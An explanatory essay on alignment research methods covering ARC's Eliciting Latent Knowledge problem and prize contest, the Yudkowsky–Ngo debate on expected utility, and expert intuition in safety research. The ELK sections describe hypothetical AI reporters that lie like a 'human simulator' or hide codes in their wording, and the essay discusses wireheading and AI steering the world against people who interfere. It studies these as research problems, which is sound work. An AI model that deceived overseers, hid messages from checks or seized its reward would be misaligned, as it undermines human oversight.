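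"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" contains a counterexample to every strategy it proposes, but Christiano, a coauthor, still gave about a 50% chance that the problem is solvable in the worst case. He and his coauthors had at first thought the hard part was finding any training signal at all that favors the translator. Several of their penalties seemed to do this in the simplest case, so they were no longer sure that one fundamental difficulty explained all the failures.

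### Does the bad case have to be likely?

Christiano and colleagues focus on the worst case partly because they fear that a method could work on human-level AI and fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. This focus also makes research faster, because they can try many strategies on paper in the time it would take to build and test one.

A breaker's case describes a failure that hasn't been ruled out, but people easily mistake it for a forecast. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an essay on the method, gives the example of *wireheading*, in which an AI trained by reward seizes control of the reward signal. The breaker argues only that rewards can't rule this out, because an agent that cares about the signal itself fits the same training data. Someone who reads a lot of alignment research could still come away thinking that researchers confidently expect wireheading.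 If a builder proposed a plan that relied on wireheading, the breaker would ask what happens if the agent doesn't do it.

One objection is that this standard rejects methods that would work. Perhaps the builder's opening strategy in the vault would produce an honest reporter and not a human simulator. TurnTrout complained in a reply to the essay that the game makes researchers assume one speculative danger after another until they are "exploring a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". His example was an AI that first learns by imitating human data and is then rewarded for approaching diamonds. He expected the early rewards to strengthen the AI's existing concept of a diamond rather than a concept of the training process. He wasn't sure of this, but he thought researchers could find out which training conditions make it true. In his experience, people who heard the breaker's story concluded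 that ordinary reward training was hopeless and stopped looking into it.

Christiano's estimates show how much the two questions differ. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he put the chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%. He thinks the methods will probably hold up in principle, but that developers could still lose control by applying them badly. He is working on a theory as a backup for the cases where the methods themselves break down.

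### Arguing for a probability

*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* describes a version of the game in which the builder has to argue only that a plan will probably work, not that it will work in every possible case. The builder also states the assumptions behind that probability. The breaker looks for plausible cases in which an assumption fails, or for cases that fit all the assumptions and still end badly.

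In the comments, the essay's author illustrated this with coin flips. The builder says at least one coin will come up heads, and the breaker answers that they could all come up tails. The builder loses by the worst-case standard however many coins there are, but by the probabilistic standard the outcome depends on the number. Ten coins all land tails about once in a thousand tries, which may be too often if the result is a catastrophe. With billions of coins, the chance is small enough to ignore.

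In the vault example, the human simulator rules out the opening strategy under the worst-case standard, and the builder has to find a new one. Under the probabilistic standard, the builder may keep the strategy but has to assume that training tends to produce the direct translator. Suppose the builder can justify 90% confidence in this assumption. The breaker points out that people will sometimes mislabel scenes and that each mistake favors the simulator, and the two agree to lower the confidence to 60%. A 40% chance of a lying reporter is far too high for a powerful AI, so the strategy fails this standard too. But the builder now knows that cleaner labels, or evidence about which kind of reporter training produces, could raise the confidence again.

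An unlikely case can matter if it suggests many others like it. If a breaker's story has a 0.5% chance of coming true and there are twenty independent stories of the same kind, the chance that at least one comes true is

1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 0.095

or nearly 10%. Each of the builder's assumptions is likewise one more way for the plan to fail, so the essay recommends using as few as possible.

It also recommends having spare arguments. For example, any two of three assumptions might be enough to show that a plan is safe. If each assumption independently has a 90% chance of being true, there is a 97% chance that at least two are true. With a single argument that needs two such assumptions, the chance that both are true is 81%. The essay warns that people can inflate this safety margin by counting arguments that aren't conclusive.

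Its author replied to TurnTrout that a builder may test an assumption if an experiment can check it. TurnTrout agreed that a game played this way would be productive, and said he had been criticizing how he remembered people playing it. They still disagreed about how much such tests would show. The author doubted that observations of today's models carry over to highly capable ones, and compared extrapolating from them to guessing the landscape beyond a hill from this side.

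### A contest without experiments

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the game to the public. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). An entry had to survive all the counterexamples ARC had published so far, so that a breaker would need a new one, but it didn't have to solve the problem. Entrants could also argue that the features of those counterexamples were impossible or contradicted each other. When ARC added a counterexample during the contest, later entries had to deal with that one too.

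The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody received the $50,000 reserved for an especially promising idea that ARC hadn't considered, or one that took a new idea to refute.

The most popular winning approach was to make the reporter useful to a second AI. The second AI uses the reporter's answers for a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, and the reporter earns a reward if the answers help. Honest answers should help more, because a simulator's answers contain only what the footage shows. But a dishonest reporter could also help by hiding a code in its choice of words. ARC thought this trick would nearly always be available, so it gave entries that the trick could defeat at most an honorable mention.

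Better entries restricted the wording and checked that the answers were consistent with each other. To defeat them, the breaker had to imagine a reporter that carries its code in invented claims about things nobody could check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC awarded these entries prizes because it considered this a substantial extra assumption about the world.

Another winning entry, by Sam Marks, used the fact that the world usually changes gradually. A thief might raise a screen in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives much the same report for the ninth and tenth attempts. The human simulator reports a theft on the first nine attempts and a safe diamond on the tenth. Training could penalize such jumps. The breaker replied with a predictor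 that stores information as sentences. Inserting the word "not" hardly changes what is stored but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

ARC had no experiment to settle disputes, so it both constructed the counterexamples and judged the entries. It acknowledged making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. Some entries failed in a case that had the same structure as a published counterexample but was not technically the same, and ARC found it unclear whether that counted as new. Luckily, in most of these entries, some other part of the proposal forced ARC to find a more complex counterexample.

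ARC sorted about 90% of the submissions into a few families and gave a counterexample or a serious objection for each family. It was pleased with the quality of the submissions, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and they were more alike than it had expected. Because the proposals overlapped so much, the failure of all 197 to solve the problem is weaker evidence against feasibility than 197 independent failures would be. The contest also had a purpose besides finding a solution. Holden Karnofsky, who took part, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that it was mostly a way for ARC to find people to hire.

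### From the vault to estimation

Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would be well on the way to a solution or would clearly understand why the problem is hard. Christiano gave only a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change their picture. A LessWrong reviewer who later looked back at their report still called the problem open.

ARC's follow-up was *mechanistic anomaly detection*. If researchers understood why a model normally does well, they could notice when it does well for a different reason, such as a camera showing a fake picture. ARC researcher Michael Winer wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody had turned this hope into a precise mathematical conjecture, and that it had mostly been put on hold. The game can't help much at that stage because a breaker needs a definite proposal to attack.

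By 2025 ARC had organized its work around a more definite claim, the *matching sampling principle*. The usual way to estimate a neural network's average output is to run it on many random inputs and take the mean. ARC conjectures that for every type of network, some method can calculate the average from the network's internal workings at least as well as sampling does. ARC wants such methods because a model may behave catastrophically too rarely for sampling to reveal it.

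The main form of the principle is about performance averaged over random networks of a given type, so a single strange network can't refute it. But a trained model is not a random network, so ARC still has to answer the worst-case objection that the model's weights might hide a dangerous algorithm. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals only what the program does, and weights might hide an algorithm in the same way. ARC had used this idea in the contest to defeat entries that tried to recognize a human simulator from its internal workings. ARC's current answer to the objection is to watch the model during training and record each new structure as it forms.

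In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor recalls finding the original vault problem philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments on current models. The Alignment Research Center has since launched another contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, for algorithms that estimate the behavior of random networks. This work is easier to check because anyone can compare an estimate with the average of a very large sample.

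Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026 and described its plan as two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior by training, and he gives this less than even odds. He sees about a 10% chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. He calls the plan "a specific and falsifiable technical bet". If it fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

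## Does a theory count as evidence if it has made no advance predictions?

A breaker defeats one proposal at a time, or at best one family of proposals. If a general theory of intelligence held for every sufficiently capable AI system, it would count against every design that relied on an exception, including designs nobody has thought of yet. Yudkowsky believes he has such a theory. In September 2021, he argued about it with Richard Ngo, a more optimistic AI safety researcher, in a long typed conversation that Soares moderated. Ngo wanted to know what the theory had ever predicted correctly before people knew the answer.

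### What Yudkowsky takes from expected utility theory

Expected utility theory describes how to choose between plans when the outcomes are uncertain. An agent gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, for how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of a plan is then

(probability of outcome 1 × its utility) + (probability of outcome 2 × its utility) + …

and the agent picks the plan with the highest total. A 50% chance of something worth 10, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 5, so it beats a certainty of something worth 4.

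People whose choices don't fit any set of utilities can lose money for nothing. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a cent for each swap. After three swaps, they have the original fruit back and are three cents poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. Yudkowsky thought people might need to work through a few dozen such cases before they really understood the theory.

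In his view the theory applies to anything that gives different weights to possible futures and spends its limited resources accordingly, even if it doesn't calculate with explicit numbers. He often calls this *consequentialism*, meaning here that actions are chosen for their expected results. If developers train an AI until it can solve many unfamiliar problems, he expects it to work roughly this way inside. It would then try to steer the world toward the outcomes it favors, whatever they are, and people who might interfere would be in its way.

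This matters for feasibility because many safety plans need AI that is powerful enough to be useful but doesn't steer the world in this way. Soares thought one of the main cruxes was whether such AI could end the danger, or at least exist long enough for people to learn to align the more dangerous kind. Yudkowsky counted an AI as powerful if it could work out how to make two strawberries identical down to their cells. He expected a relentless consequentialist to reach that level first, so any safer method would come too late.

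### Predictions that everybody already believed

Ngo first asked whether successful predictions in economics were important evidence for the theory. Yudkowsky answered that the Apollo space program was much deeper evidence, because evolution shaped human brains for life on the savanna and the same brains got people to the moon. When Ngo kept asking for predictions, Yudkowsky said that people will want some things more than others, think some possibilities more likely than others, and act in ways they expect will get them what they want. The theory also predicts that if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, that person will look for a way around it.

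Anyone could have predicted all this without the theory. Yudkowsky thought that was normal for such a simple theory, and he compared it with evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy orgasms. A skeptic may call that prediction common sense, but Yudkowsky argued that the skeptic overlooks how different the facts could have been, since organisms might just as well want to roll down hills if evolution had not shaped our minds.

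Ngo agreed that fitting known facts is important evidence. But he said that when a theory fit the known data beautifully, people have often greatly overestimated how much the data favored it. He thought advance predictions were about the only reliable protection against this mistake. He also thought it would be strange for a theory to make strong claims about AI that nobody can check yet, but no new claims about anything people can check now.

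When Ngo was asked for an example of a novel prediction from probability theory, he named most applications of the central limit theorem, which says roughly that averages of many independent random quantities follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that he could then claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success for his theory, and that this seemed too easy. A reader of the transcript was willing to count those algorithms. Reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by reward, relies on an equation that keeps expected utilities consistent from one step to the next. This shows that the theory is useful to engineers, but it is weaker evidence that expected utility also appears in systems that engineers did not design to use it.

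### Two data points

Yudkowsky's main defense was that there is very little data to predict. He saw only two major data points on general intelligence, natural selection and humans. People can work out what each theory implies about those two, even though they already know the facts, or they can "claim to give up in great humble modesty" and then forecast from other theories that they never state. He argued that someone who expects a decade of useful and harmless AI is also relying on some theory of how intelligence works.

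Yudkowsky said he adjusted his confidence to the evidence he had. If the question had been about thermodynamics, he would have told Ngo that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. Here he felt more like someone lost in a forest, who tries to work out which way is north and then walks with less confidence than a person with a map. Ngo answered that he thought people were less lost than that, so weaknesses in the theory that implies they are lost were relevant. He also thought the small number of data points made the lack of predictions look worse, since a theory of intelligent agents should have led to some discovery about the two examples available.

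Humans and chimpanzees are only two data points, and more than one theory can fit them. In written notes that Ngo and Yudkowsky exchanged after the conversation, Ngo expected Yudkowsky to treat the gap between the two species as an example of a sharp change in how minds work. Ngo doubted this because human and chimpanzee brains are so similar and the change happened quickly. He thought the gap arose because chimpanzees had no accumulated culture, so evolution did little to direct their intelligence toward technology. AI systems learn from human culture from the beginning, so he didn't expect them to make a similar jump. Both explanations came after the gap was known, so the gap alone does little to show which is right.

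Ngo admitted that his position had the same weakness he criticized in Yudkowsky's. He argued that memorizing patterns and general intelligence lie on a continuum, which fits the success of language models, but he wrote that this argument "loses points for being post-hoc". Before OpenAI's GPT models, he had been closer to Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky had already complained that people ask for advance predictions very selectively. When Ngo brought up an essay by Christiano on how fast AI will take off, Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo had looked for detailed predictions there too.

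### Does it matter which came first?

Philosophers have argued about this question since at least the nineteenth century. William Whewell thought a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result must be true. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes should impress only "the ignorant vulgar". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the debate since then. An *accommodation* is a match with facts already known, usually because the theorist built the theory to fit them.

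In an intermediate case, the theorist could have known a fact but didn't use it to build the theory. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves around the Sun slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity can explain. Astronomers knew this long before Einstein published general relativity, which gives the right figure. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, calls this a prediction because Mercury's motion seems to have played no role in constructing the theory. *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* (2017), on the philosophy blog Error Statistics, mentions the view that Mercury's motion was better evidence for Einstein's theory than the bending of starlight, which he predicted before anyone had measured it.

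Even facts that a theorist used to build a theory can be strong evidence for it. Suppose you draw a ticket from an urn a thousand times, putting it back each time, and 30% of the draws are black. You propose that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black. You built this hypothesis from the data, and the data support it very well. The philosopher Colin Howson used an example like this against the view that facts used to build a theory never count as evidence for it.

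Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, uses coin tosses to illustrate why advance predictions seem more impressive. One person watches 99 tosses, lists the results and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results beforehand, also ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both assert the same sequence, and the same 99 tosses support it. Yet most people would give the first person's prediction for the last toss a 50% chance of being right and be almost certain of the second person's.

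According to Maher, the successful predictions are evidence about the person's method. Someone who is only guessing gets 99 tosses right about once in 6 × 10^29 attempts, so it is far more probable that the person has some secret way of knowing the results, even if that seemed absurd at first. Reading back known results provides no evidence about the method. Prediction loses this advantage if we already know that the method is reliable or that it is pure guesswork.

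Maher thinks the history of the periodic table shows the same effect. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleyev's table had 62 elements, and he described three undiscovered elements that would fill gaps in it. After chemists found the first one, they became much more confident about the other two. The Royal Society gave him a medal after chemists found the second, without waiting for the third. Two more elements added little to the data from the first 62, so Maher concludes that chemists were impressed because Mendeleyev had predicted them. Historians and philosophers still disagree about how much the predictions mattered to the chemists.

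Advance prediction matters less when everyone can see the pattern. The philosopher Marc Lange changed the coin example so that the first 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. We would then trust a person who had seen the tosses about as much as one who had predicted them. Yudkowsky says the structure he has in mind is very simple, so Lange's example helps his case if other people can also see that it is simple.

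Hitchcock and Sober (2004) reach a similar conclusion from statistics in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*. *Overfitting* means matching the accidents in a set of data along with the real pattern. One standard way to limit it is to score a model by how well it fits the data (the logarithm of the data's probability under the model's best version) minus the number of values the modeler could adjust. If a model with two adjustable values has a fit of −50 and one with ten has a fit of −45, their scores are −52 and −55, so the simpler model scores higher despite its worse fit. Anyone who can calculate these scores doesn't need to know whether the modeler saw the data first. If we can't inspect the model, a record of successful predictions is a sign that the modeler didn't overfit.

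It is hard to say how many adjustable values expected utility theory has. Ngo asked about an agent whose sense of honor leads it to turn down money. An observer can always say that the agent values honor, which makes the choice fit the theory. The theory can be made to fit almost any single choice this way, so the fit is very weak evidence. Checking the fit becomes informative when the observer has to state the utilities beforehand, or when an agent's choices go around in a circle, as in the fruit example.

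### The problem of old evidence

There seems to be a technical reason why known facts can't support a theory at all. Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, raised it as an objection to using Bayes' rule as an account of scientific reasoning. Write P(H) for the probability of a hypothesis, and P(H | E) for its probability given some evidence. If people already know the evidence, its probability is 1, whether or not they assume the hypothesis. Bayes' rule then gives

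P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E) = 1 × P(H) / 1 = P(H)

so the evidence changes nothing. By this reasoning Mercury's orbit could not have supported general relativity, though physicists clearly thought it did.

Howson's answer was to use the probabilities people would have assigned if they hadn't known the fact. For Mercury, the likelihood ratio then compares how probable the observed motion would be under Einstein's theory and under the alternatives, for someone who had never looked at Mercury. Jefferys goes further in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data* and says that Glymour's argument contains an elementary error.

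This is easier to do for Mercury's orbit than for minds. For minds, we would have to estimate how likely evolved problem-solvers are to weigh outcomes if expected utility theory is a poor guide to intelligence, and do so as if we had never met a human being. Yudkowsky tries to help people imagine this with his example of organisms that want to roll down hills, but the example doesn't give us a probability.

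### How much is a known fact worth?

Suppose a fact is certain if a theory is true and has a 25% chance if the theory is false. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.25 = 4, so someone who gave the theory odds of 1:3 (a 25% probability) moves to 4:3 (57%).

This calculation assumes that the theorist derived the fact honestly and correctly. Now suppose there is a 60% chance that the theorist would have bent the derivation, perhaps without noticing, to fit whatever the facts turned out to be. If the theory is false, the chance of seeing a fit is now

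0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7

A derivation adjusted to match the known result always fits, while an honest one fits a quarter of the time. The ratio falls to 1/0.7, or about 1.4, and the same person's confidence rises only from 25% to 32%. If the theorist had published the prediction before anyone knew the result, nobody could have adjusted it to match, and the ratio would have stayed at 4.

More facts of the same kind add little evidence, because a theorist who bends one derivation will probably bend the others too. The table gives the combined likelihood ratio for several facts, each with a 25% chance if the theory is false, assuming that the theorist bends either all of the derivations or none.

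| Facts that fit | Predicted in advance | Already known, 5% chance of bending | Already known, 60% chance of bending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 16 | 9.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 20 | 1.7 |

If there is a 60% chance that a false theory could be bent to fit the known facts, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7, however many of those facts the theory explains. This limit expresses Ngo's worry about elegant theories in numbers. If the chance is 5%, explaining five known facts is strong evidence, though still far weaker than five advance predictions.

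Ngo and Yudkowsky came close to this point. Ngo said that any theory can make the same kind of claims about known and unknown things. Yudkowsky replied that this happens only when a fallible person derives the predictions incorrectly. Ngo answered that whether Yudkowsky had derived his own predictions correctly was "the very point at hand".

The calculation shows that a theory without advance predictions can count as evidence, and that how much it counts depends on how far we trust the derivation. Yudkowsky may reasonably use a lower chance of bending than Ngo does, since he can examine his own reasoning. In the comments under the transcript, Ngo said he was asking what outside observers should believe when they don't have time to absorb all of Yudkowsky's intuitions. Yudkowsky had said that much of his knowledge came from long practice with such generalizations, and that trying to pass on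 its real source "feels doomed".

The 25% figure is also open to dispute. Ngo agrees that people want things and make plans, so his view makes those facts about as probable as Yudkowsky's does, and the likelihood ratio between the two views is close to 1. The facts are strong evidence only against the view that people don't plan, which nobody in the conversation held.

### Could anyone show that the theory is wrong?

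Several readers defended Yudkowsky by comparing his theory with thermodynamics. If an inventor showed them a heat engine that seemed to exceed the maximum efficiency thermodynamics allows, they would look for a hidden source of energy before they doubted the physics. Another reader pointed out that the conservation of energy follows from deeper facts about physical laws. Someone who understands the derivation has little need for further advance predictions. A critic could change this person's mind only by finding a mistake in the derivation or showing that the laws of physics lack the property it relies on.

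A reader more sympathetic to Ngo accepted much of this but still wanted to know which part of Yudkowsky's theory someone could try to disprove. Thermodynamics has precise terms, so physicists agree on what would violate it. Ngo doubted that the same was true of expected utility outside a few artificial settings. He compared asking how the theory is wrong about AI to asking how fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy. Money does flow, but that statement is too vague to test. He also worried about theories that can be made to fit any result. Someone who sees AI as the next stage of capitalism could treat almost anything AI does, including killing everyone, as another example of capitalism at work.

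Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was judging the theory by the wrong standard. People would ask Newton how he knew that the planets move as his equations describe, but they wouldn't make him prove that calculus is powerful before he could use it on them. For AI, the corresponding question is how we know that a trained system will end up close to what expected utility theory describes.

The researcher John Wentworth made an advance prediction about bacteria. A bacterium needs energy, amino acids, fats and other supplies, and can often convert one into another. Wentworth predicted that at any given time we can assign each substance a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction that uses up more value than it produces. Suppose a cell can turn A into B, B into C and C back into A, and each step burns energy worth one unit, so a full cycle wastes three units. To justify all three steps, B must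 be worth at least one unit more than A, C at least one more than B, and A at least one more than C. A would then have to be worth at least three units more than itself, which is impossible, so the cell should shut down at least one of the reactions.

Wentworth hadn't seen any experiments on this. Biologists may already have relevant measurements, but a match would still count in his favor because he didn't use them to build the prediction. If a cell did waste energy in such a circle, he would expect a closer look to reveal some useful function, such as a faster response to changes. If it didn't, he would count that very heavily against the theory. Ngo called the example very useful and thought that collecting more like it was one of the most promising ways to make progress.

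Applying the theory to AI would require a large further inference even if it succeeded with bacteria. Natural selection has acted on bacteria for billions of years and selected against waste, whereas developers train neural networks differently. Another commenter noted that some people care more about helping or respecting particular others than about reaching a goal of their own. If training can produce that kind of motivation in an AI, success with bacteria would provide little evidence about how dangerous the AI is.

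Some impressive events would also do little to show which theory is right. In his notes, Ngo expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems while it was still far from general intelligence. Yudkowsky commented that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before the world ends. Suppose Ngo's view makes such a proof 80% likely and Yudkowsky's makes it 60% likely. A proof would then favor Ngo's view by a likelihood ratio of only 4/3. Yudkowsky was much less comfortable with an AI designing molecular machines before the world ends, so that would be a better test. Researchers also look for disagreements they can turn into bets and settle sooner.

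### The Law of Earlier Failure

A theory can be correct and still be about the wrong thing. Ngo opened the conversation with Yudkowsky's older argument about *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI improves its own design and the better version improves it further. Yudkowsky had used the idea in 2008 against the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that AI would advance as quickly as Yudkowsky expected. Deep learning then produced rapid progress without recursive self-improvement, largely because developers trained bigger networks with far more computing power.

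Yudkowsky explained his mistake with what he calls the *Law of Earlier Failure*. People tend to imagine a project failing at an interesting challenge, but most projects fail earlier at some boring step. A company's founders might worry about serving a million users and then be unable to hire enough programmers to build the app. Hanson's argument also failed at an earlier and more boring point than the one Yudkowsky had attacked. Yudkowsky had concentrated on an interesting way for AI to improve and on his strongest argument against Hanson, and had missed that scaling AI up might be enough. He also blamed himself for paying too much attention to an audience that took Hanson seriously, which kept him from considering how reality might differ from his own beliefs in either direction.

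Yudkowsky didn't think any of this refuted recursive self-improvement. He had always meant it as a claim about what happens once AI is capable enough, not about how AI gets there. In his terms, he had made a correct argument about the wrong subject matter. Ngo replied that people had used the argument to forecast the future, which requires the additional premise that nothing else will happen first to make the argument less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed and said he had learned to state such premises explicitly.

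Ngo thought that the argument from expected utility needs the same premise. Suppose someone is 95% sure that the theory is right about highly capable, goal-directed AI, and thinks there is a 50% chance that this kind of AI will be the first to matter. The chance that the theory describes the situation people will face is 0.95 × 0.5, or about 48%. Better evidence about humans or bacteria could raise the 95%, but it wouldn't raise the 50% much.

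Yudkowsky accepted that another surprising revolution might come before AGI, but he objected to counting on a particular surprise that would make alignment easier. He compared this to hoping to win the lottery because the first ball is a 37. He gave less than a 10% chance that an unexpected development would save humanity, largely because people seemed so unprepared to use one.

Ngo wrote in notes afterwards that he thought the risk from AI was higher than he had believed. He had become less optimistic about how well governments would respond, but found Yudkowsky's arguments about consequentialism less convincing than he had expected.

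## How much weight do experienced researchers' intuitions deserve?

Yudkowsky said that much of his knowledge came from long practice and that he couldn't pass on its real source. Many researchers similarly feel that a safety proposal is promising or hopeless before they can say why. If that feeling comes from skill, others would be foolish to ignore it. But unskilled people have strong feelings too, and people can't tell from the feeling itself whether theirs comes from skill.

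### When practice produces skill

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) examines when intuition deserves trust. Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments are often wrong, wrote it with fellow psychologist Gary Klein, who had spent much of his studying experts whose intuitions worked. They wrote that they had expected to disagree on many issues but found that they mostly agreed.

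Klein had studied commanders of firefighting crews. He expected them to choose between two plans, but they usually thought of only one, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they saw a problem. Other researchers studied nurses in newborn intensive care units, who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. The researchers asked about particular cases and found the signs the nurses were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

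Kahneman's formative experience was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were close to worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

Kahneman and Klein explain both cases by treating intuition as recognition. Something in the situation brings back a memory, and the memory supplies the answer. This can work only if the environment is regular enough that certain signs reliably accompany certain outcomes, and the person has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn the signs. A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, and a commander sees many fires. But if a public sign predicted a stock's price, traders would already have acted on it, so a trader has nothing to learn from. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise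 in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions appears only under conditions like these.

Long experience doesn't help much if the conditions for reliable intuition are missing. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected long-term political forecasts for fifteen years and found that highly educated specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers. The same doubt applies to expert forecasts of AI risk, but less to mathematicians' intuitions, because mathematicians see some of their conjectures settled.

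Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He examined these patients by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so he infected them and his predictions kept coming true.

### Do safety researchers get that kind of practice?

AI safety researchers make many kinds of judgment, and some meet the two conditions much better than others. Roughly:

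| Judgment | Do past cases resemble the new one? | When does the researcher find out? |
|---|---|---|
| This training run will become unstable | Usually | Within hours or days |
| This counterexample defeats that proposal | Often | Within minutes, if colleagues can check it |
| This result will hold for next year's models | Sometimes | Within a year or so |
| This approach will align AI far more capable than people | Nobody knows | Nobody has found out yet |

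Nobody has seen a safety approach succeed or fail on AI far more capable than people, so nobody has had practice at judging which ones will succeed. A researcher may still have excellent intuitions about the other judgments in the table. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and think it is the rule among professionals. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail.

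An intuition about feasibility often combines several claims, and it helps to ask for them separately. Suppose an experienced researcher says that a method is doomed because the training signal will be too noisy. The claim about noise deserves a lot of weight, since the researcher has probably seen many noisy signals, but the implied claim that nobody will find a way around the noise deserves less.

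Feedback in AI safety can also resemble the doctor's. If respected people call an approach hopeless, few others will work on it, and it will make little progress. That lack of progress then seems to confirm the original judgment. TurnTrout similarly complained that people who heard the breaker's story about reward training stopped looking into it.

Kahneman and Klein found that people's confidence in their intuitions is a poor guide to which ones to trust, because people tend to feel confident when their information fits together well, even if it isn't good information. Several weak pieces of evidence that agree can therefore make researchers much too confident. This is a danger in a field where, as Rice complained, arguments keep returning to the same few examples.

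People also tend to replace a hard question with an easier one without noticing. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a student who could read fluently at age four. When asked to guess her grades at the end of university, most people pick grades about as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only weakly related. Similarly, someone asked whether a safety approach will work may be reporting how clever the proposal seemed.

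### How often do safety researchers agree?

If researchers can recognize good safety research, two of them looking at the same proposals should usually prefer the same ones. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this in *TASTE* (August 2026). They wanted to know whether AI models could judge safety research, so they first had to measure how well people agree.

The team began with 93 project proposals that researchers had written for an Anthropic fellowship program. Each described about four months of experiments for one or two people. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 inferred a question that might have led to each proposal. It then wrote 135 new proposals, three for each of 45 such questions, some of which the team had written.

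Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience served as judges. Four of them scored the proposals for each question from 1 (resembles typical language model output) to 5 (could have come from a full-time safety researcher), and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They had 90 minutes for fifteen proposals, or six minutes per proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs for about twelve minutes per question and revised their scores.

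Baig and colleagues compared each judge's preferences with those of the two judges in the other pair, who had not taken part in that judge's discussion. Before the discussions, judges from different pairs agreed 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Discussion didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. It helped only when judges were still strongly confident after talking. Those preferences matched the other pair's 68% of the time, compared with 59% for strongly confident preferences before discussion. However, the 68% is based on only about 60 comparisons, and one judge made roughly half of them.

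For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident judge had scored at least two points apart. This gave 92 pairs, including pairs of proposals written for different questions. Often no other judge had scored both proposals, so the team took one score for each from the judges in the other discussion pair and checked which was higher. The result matched the first judge's preference an estimated 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another judge had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. At least one judge found each of these choices easy, so agreement on a typical pair would be lower.

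The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the preferred answer on 60% of the pairs, up from 48% when it had less time to reason. The other models did about as well as guessing, including two that were newer than Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why they disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

- 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations or how future AI would behave.
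- 21% came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and how easy the project would be.
- In 17%, one judge had misread the proposal.
- In 9%, one judge didn't know about relevant earlier work.
- In 6%, both judges found the text confusing.
- In 5%, it was unclear how closely a proposal had to answer the question.

The rest had other causes.

The last four causes on the list account for 37% of the disagreements, and careful reading or a shared paper could remove most of those. The 21% are mainly disagreements about what makes research valuable. In one case, one judge liked a proposal because it was a simple first step, the other disliked it because it wasn't new, and they agreed to disagree. Only the 23% are like the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano, where both sides understand the proposal but expect different outcomes.

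Discussion may have helped more than averaging because it can remove a misreading, while averaging still gives the misreading half the weight. Averaging the scores that strongly confident judges and their partners had given before the discussion produced 57% agreement with the other pair, no better than the 59% without averaging.

### Agreement and accuracy

Nobody carried out the 135 projects, so TASTE measures whether judges agree with each other and not whether the proposals would have worked. But agreement still tells us something about accuracy. Suppose that one of two proposals really is better. Whenever two judges disagree about which one, exactly one of them is right. If they agree 53% of the time, and are right every single time they agree, their average accuracy is

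0.53 + 0.47 / 2 = 0.765

so it can't be higher than 76.5%. Low agreement puts a ceiling on accuracy. High agreement doesn't put a floor under it, since two judges can agree on everything and always be wrong.

To get an actual estimate we have to assume something about the judges' mistakes. If each judge is right with probability *p* and their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

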